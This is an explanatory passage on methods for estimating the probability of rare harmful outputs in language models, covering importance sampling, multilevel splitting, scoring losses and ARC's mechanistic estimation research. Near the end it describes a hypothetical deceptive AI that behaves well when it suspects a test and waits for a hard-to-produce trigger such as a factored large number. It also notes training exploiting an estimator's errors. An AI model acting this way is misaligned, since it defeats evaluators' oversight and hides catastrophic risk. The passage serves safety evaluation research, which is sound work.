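*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduces a method called Quadratic Logit Decomposition. It splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts, one that points towards the unwanted output and a remainder. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every remainder, which turns n real activations into n² artificial ones. If a failure needs an unusual value of both parts, each with a probability of one in 10,000, then 65,536 runs will probably never show the two together. But each unusual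 value should appear six or seven times, so about 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations will contain both, which gives the correct estimate of 10⁻⁸. The estimate is wrong if the parts are related in a way that correlation does not capture.

*Multilevel splitting* breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a score s that measures how close a case is to failure, and levels L₁, L₂ and so on that lead up to the failure itself:

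Pr(failure) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … 

1. Draw a set of cases and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level so that a fixed share, such as a tenth, lies above it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors to restore the original number, and move each copy at random, rejecting any move that takes it below the level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches the failure, then multiply the shares together.

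If a tenth of cases pass each of six levels, the estimated probability is one in a million. With 1,000 cases per level and ideal random moves, the standard error is about 23% of the estimate. The method does not work if the score stays the same as inputs get closer to causing the failure, as when a model behaves normally on everything except one exact phrase.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied multilevel splitting to language-model activations, which allow small random moves that text does not. Their score is the margin by which the model rates the unwanted word above its best alternative, so failure begins at a score of zero. The random moves follow a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to ordinary activations. In their tuning runs, using a normal distribution instead typically made the loss about five times as high. Some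 of the extreme activations the method reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

### Tests against known probabilities

Wu and Hilton, who worked at the Alignment Research Center, tested importance sampling and activation extrapolation on failures that were rare enough to be hard to estimate but common enough for the estimates to be checked. A model "failed" when its top choice for the next token was one particular token. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and drew inputs from eight artificial distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and random English words.

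For each model and distribution, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true token probabilities, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had a budget of 65,536 model calls. With that budget, random sampling would more often than not find no examples of even the most common of these tokens.

One importance sampling method changed the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token tended to raise the model's score for the target. Another used a random walk that scored the whole input, so it could find combinations of tokens that matter only together. On average, both beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat a normal distribution fitted to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. That fit was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token.

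The first kind of importance sampling did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. Performance also varied considerably between input distributions, so an evaluator could not have picked the best method from model size alone.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to a more realistic problem, estimating the chance that a language model will give a harmful answer to a particular query. They sampled answers from versions of the model that were made more likely to misbehave, then weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for made-up facts and for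 sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Needing fewer samples makes it more practical to look for rare harmful answers that a test with one answer per query misses.

The brute-force estimates used 10,000 samples per query, so they are a good check only on probabilities well above one in 10,000. At a probability of one in 10,000, that many samples would contain one harmful answer on average, and none 37% of the time. Agreement at higher probabilities is some evidence that the lower estimates are right too, but at lower probabilities the altered version might miss some kinds of harmful answer without anyone noticing. Finding rare queries on which the model always fails still requires a separate search.

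### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

Even when researchers know the true probabilities, they have to decide how to compare the estimates with them. Suppose the true risk is 10⁻⁶. The squared error is 8.1 × 10⁻¹³ for an estimate of 10⁻⁷ and 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ for an estimate of 10⁻⁵. Both estimates are wrong by a factor of ten, but the squared error is 100 times as large for the one that overstates the risk.

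Wu and Hilton used Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

This gives a penalty of 6.7 for the estimate of 10⁻⁷, 1.4 for 10⁻⁵, and zero for an exact estimate. A tenfold underestimate gets the same penalty whether the true risk is one in 1,000 or one in a billion, so the more common failures do not dominate the average penalty.

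Squared error between the logarithms of p and q is not a proper loss, although it also treats all scales alike and penalises tenfold errors in either direction equally. Suppose an evaluator thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁸. The overall probability of harm is then about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is the best report under Itakura–Saito loss, but under squared log error the best report is 10⁻⁶, which is 50 times too low.

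Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, and importance sampling produces an estimate of zero whenever it finds no failures. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each method's estimate x with ax^c + b, and fitted the three constants using the true probabilities of other tokens. This shows how much information the estimates contain, but an evaluator who faces an unknown risk has no true probabilities to fit the constants to.

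Parulekar and Liu's Shifted-Power Bregman loss avoids this step. It belongs to the same family as the proper scores described earlier, which put different weights on different decision thresholds c. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p^(α−2−γ) ∫ |p − c| (c + ε)^(−α) dc, with c running between q and p

The parameter α sets the balance between the penalties for underestimates and overestimates. A larger value puts more weight on low thresholds, where only underestimates cause errors. The table shows the penalty for tenfold errors when the other two parameters are zero.

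| α | Related score | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Squared error | 0.405 | 40.5 |
| 1 | Log score, for small probabilities | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | None in common use | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito | 6.7 | 1.4 |

The second row shows that the log score, despite its advantage over the Brier score, penalises overestimating a small risk more than underestimating it by the same factor. Even a thousandfold underestimate receives a penalty of only 5.9, which is less than the penalty for a tenfold overestimate.

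The parameter γ gives extra weight to the rarest events. When γ is 1, the same relative error counts ten times as much for an event that is ten times as rare. The shift ε keeps the penalty for an estimate of zero finite, but still very large. In one of Parulekar and Liu's settings, with α at 2 and ε at 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million risk receives a penalty of about 3 million. A few such estimates can determine a method's average penalty, so the choice of ε matters. However, the rankings in their experiments stayed the same when they varied ε across four orders of magnitude.

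With this loss, Parulekar and Liu compared their splitting method with Wu and Hilton's methods on the same models and input distributions. At α = 1.5, where the loss penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. At α = 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat splitting. The decomposition method tended to overestimate the risk, especially for the rarest tokens, and so avoided the heavy penalties for underestimates. Importance sampling, which had come first in the original test, often returned zero for the rarest tokens and lost much of its advantage without the adjustment.

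The best estimator therefore depends on how harmful it would be to underestimate risk. The people responsible for a deployment should decide this before they see the results. Overestimating is useful in an audit for catastrophic failures, but multiplying a less biased estimate by a stated safety factor is safer than relying on a bias that happened to be upward in one benchmark. Splitting's errors also varied more from token to token, so the factor might have to be large.

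The true probabilities also have errors. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, the 4.3 billion inputs produce the target token only about four times, which leaves a standard error of 48%. That is small compared with the spread of the estimators' errors, but it makes comparisons on the rarest tokens less reliable. A larger concern is that estimators are mainly meant for cases where brute force fails, and researchers cannot score them there.

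### Estimates that do not need a failing input

Importance sampling and red-teaming both have to find an input that makes the model fail. The Alignment Research Center argues that this may be too hard for the most dangerous failures, and that evaluators should look for methods that don't need a failing input.

Wu and Hilton give an example in which such an estimate is easy. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits that looks random. No computer can find an input that produces a particular string, so importance sampling would return zero. But someone who knows how the function behaves can treat its output as random and estimate the probability of that string as 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

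The centre is most concerned about an AI system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test and causes harm only when it is confident that the situation is real. A red team might never fool such a system. But the system would probably mistake a very small share of test inputs for real situations, which would make its probability of causing a catastrophe far higher than that of a harmless system, which would have to take a complex catastrophic action by accident. Even an estimate of this probability that was wrong by several orders of magnitude could therefore be enough to distinguish the two systems.

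Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how knowledge of a model's structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe occurs only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one catastrophe, but a few million runs are enough for a rough estimate of each condition's probability, and the evaluator can multiply the three estimates.

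The estimate is valid only if the three conditions are independent. Suppose that one input in 10 million triggers all three through a common cause. Each condition can still have a probability of one in a million, so the evaluator's measurements would look the same, but catastrophes would be 100 billion times as common as estimated. If the common cause is inside the network, a careful analysis could find it. But if the same unusual users or situations produce all three conditions, no analysis of the network alone will reveal the cause.

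The centre's general approach is to pass a whole distribution through the network, so that people do not have to spot such structure by hand. The evaluator specifies the distribution of inputs, approximates the distribution of activations in the first layer, uses that to approximate the second, and continues until the last layer gives an estimated probability of catastrophe. The simplest version models each layer's activations as a multivariate normal distribution with the right averages and correlations. The centre calls methods like this mechanistic because they derive their estimates from the network's weights instead of generalising from examples of its behaviour.

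Its main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any kind of network, a mechanistic method can be at least as accurate as random sampling in about the same computing time. The method would take as input an explanation of the particular network. This explanation would be at most a fixed multiple of the network's size, and might be just as incomprehensible to people as the network. In one version of the conjecture, developers could build the explanation during training with about as much compute as the training uses. The term "mechanistic" has no formal definition yet, so the conjecture is not fully precise.

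Matching the accuracy of random sampling would not be enough for very rare failures. With a million samples and a failure probability of 10⁻¹², the typical error of random sampling is about 10⁻⁹, which is 1,000 times the probability being estimated. The centre hopes that a method that never does worse than sampling would do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit.

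### Evidence for the approach

Quadratic Logit Decomposition, an early attempt at this kind of estimate, performed worse than importance sampling in Wu and Hilton's test. The centre said at the time that none of its methods had beaten importance sampling in experiments.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) obtained a much stronger result for a simpler kind of network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. The weights were random, as they are before training, and the inputs followed a normal distribution. Their method tracks the averages and correlations of each layer's activations, plus higher-order terms that describe how the activations depart from a normal distribution.

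The researchers proved that, for networks of a fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, their best method needs less computation than random sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, if the required error is small enough. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the method sometimes matched random sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation.

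The method did particularly well on rare events. The researchers changed the final step of the network so that its output was the probability of exceeding a high threshold, and gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. For probabilities of around two in a million, its typical error was under 30%. With the same amount of computation, random sampling would estimate the probability as zero 99% of the time. The method outperformed all the alternatives tested until probabilities fell to around two in 100 million.

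Its advantage shrank in deeper networks. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than random sampling at this width. The comparison also counts arithmetic operations, but the current software often takes longer to run than sampling.

The main difficulty is extending the method from random networks to trained ones. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular higher-order departures from the normal distribution important, and the method would need guidance on which ones to track. When the researchers used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, training worked but was slightly less efficient than with the ordinary method, perhaps because the network stopped being random as it learned.

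Even tiny trained networks are difficult to analyse. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, whereas leading language models have billions or more. The centre would consider it a major breakthrough to match random sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo models, including one with just 432 parameters. It has also launched a public contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, but the task is to improve estimates for random networks rather than trained ones.

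The approach also needs a distribution of inputs that an evaluator can write down, such as random tokens or normally distributed numbers. Real conversations don't meet that condition. An evaluator could use the outputs of a second language model as the inputs, though the estimate would then apply only to the kinds of conversations that model generates. A deceptive system could also wait for a signal that is astronomically unlikely under any such distribution, such as the factors of a number too large for today's computers to factor. The estimated risk would be close to zero until someone factored the number.

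If the estimates did work, developers could use them to reduce risk as well as measure it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers find failing inputs and train the model on them. Training against a mechanistic estimate could also lower the probability of failures that nobody has found. But training can lower the estimate by exploiting its errors, as happens with reward models. The plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate when models are trained against it, which is a harder standard than any test so far has applied.
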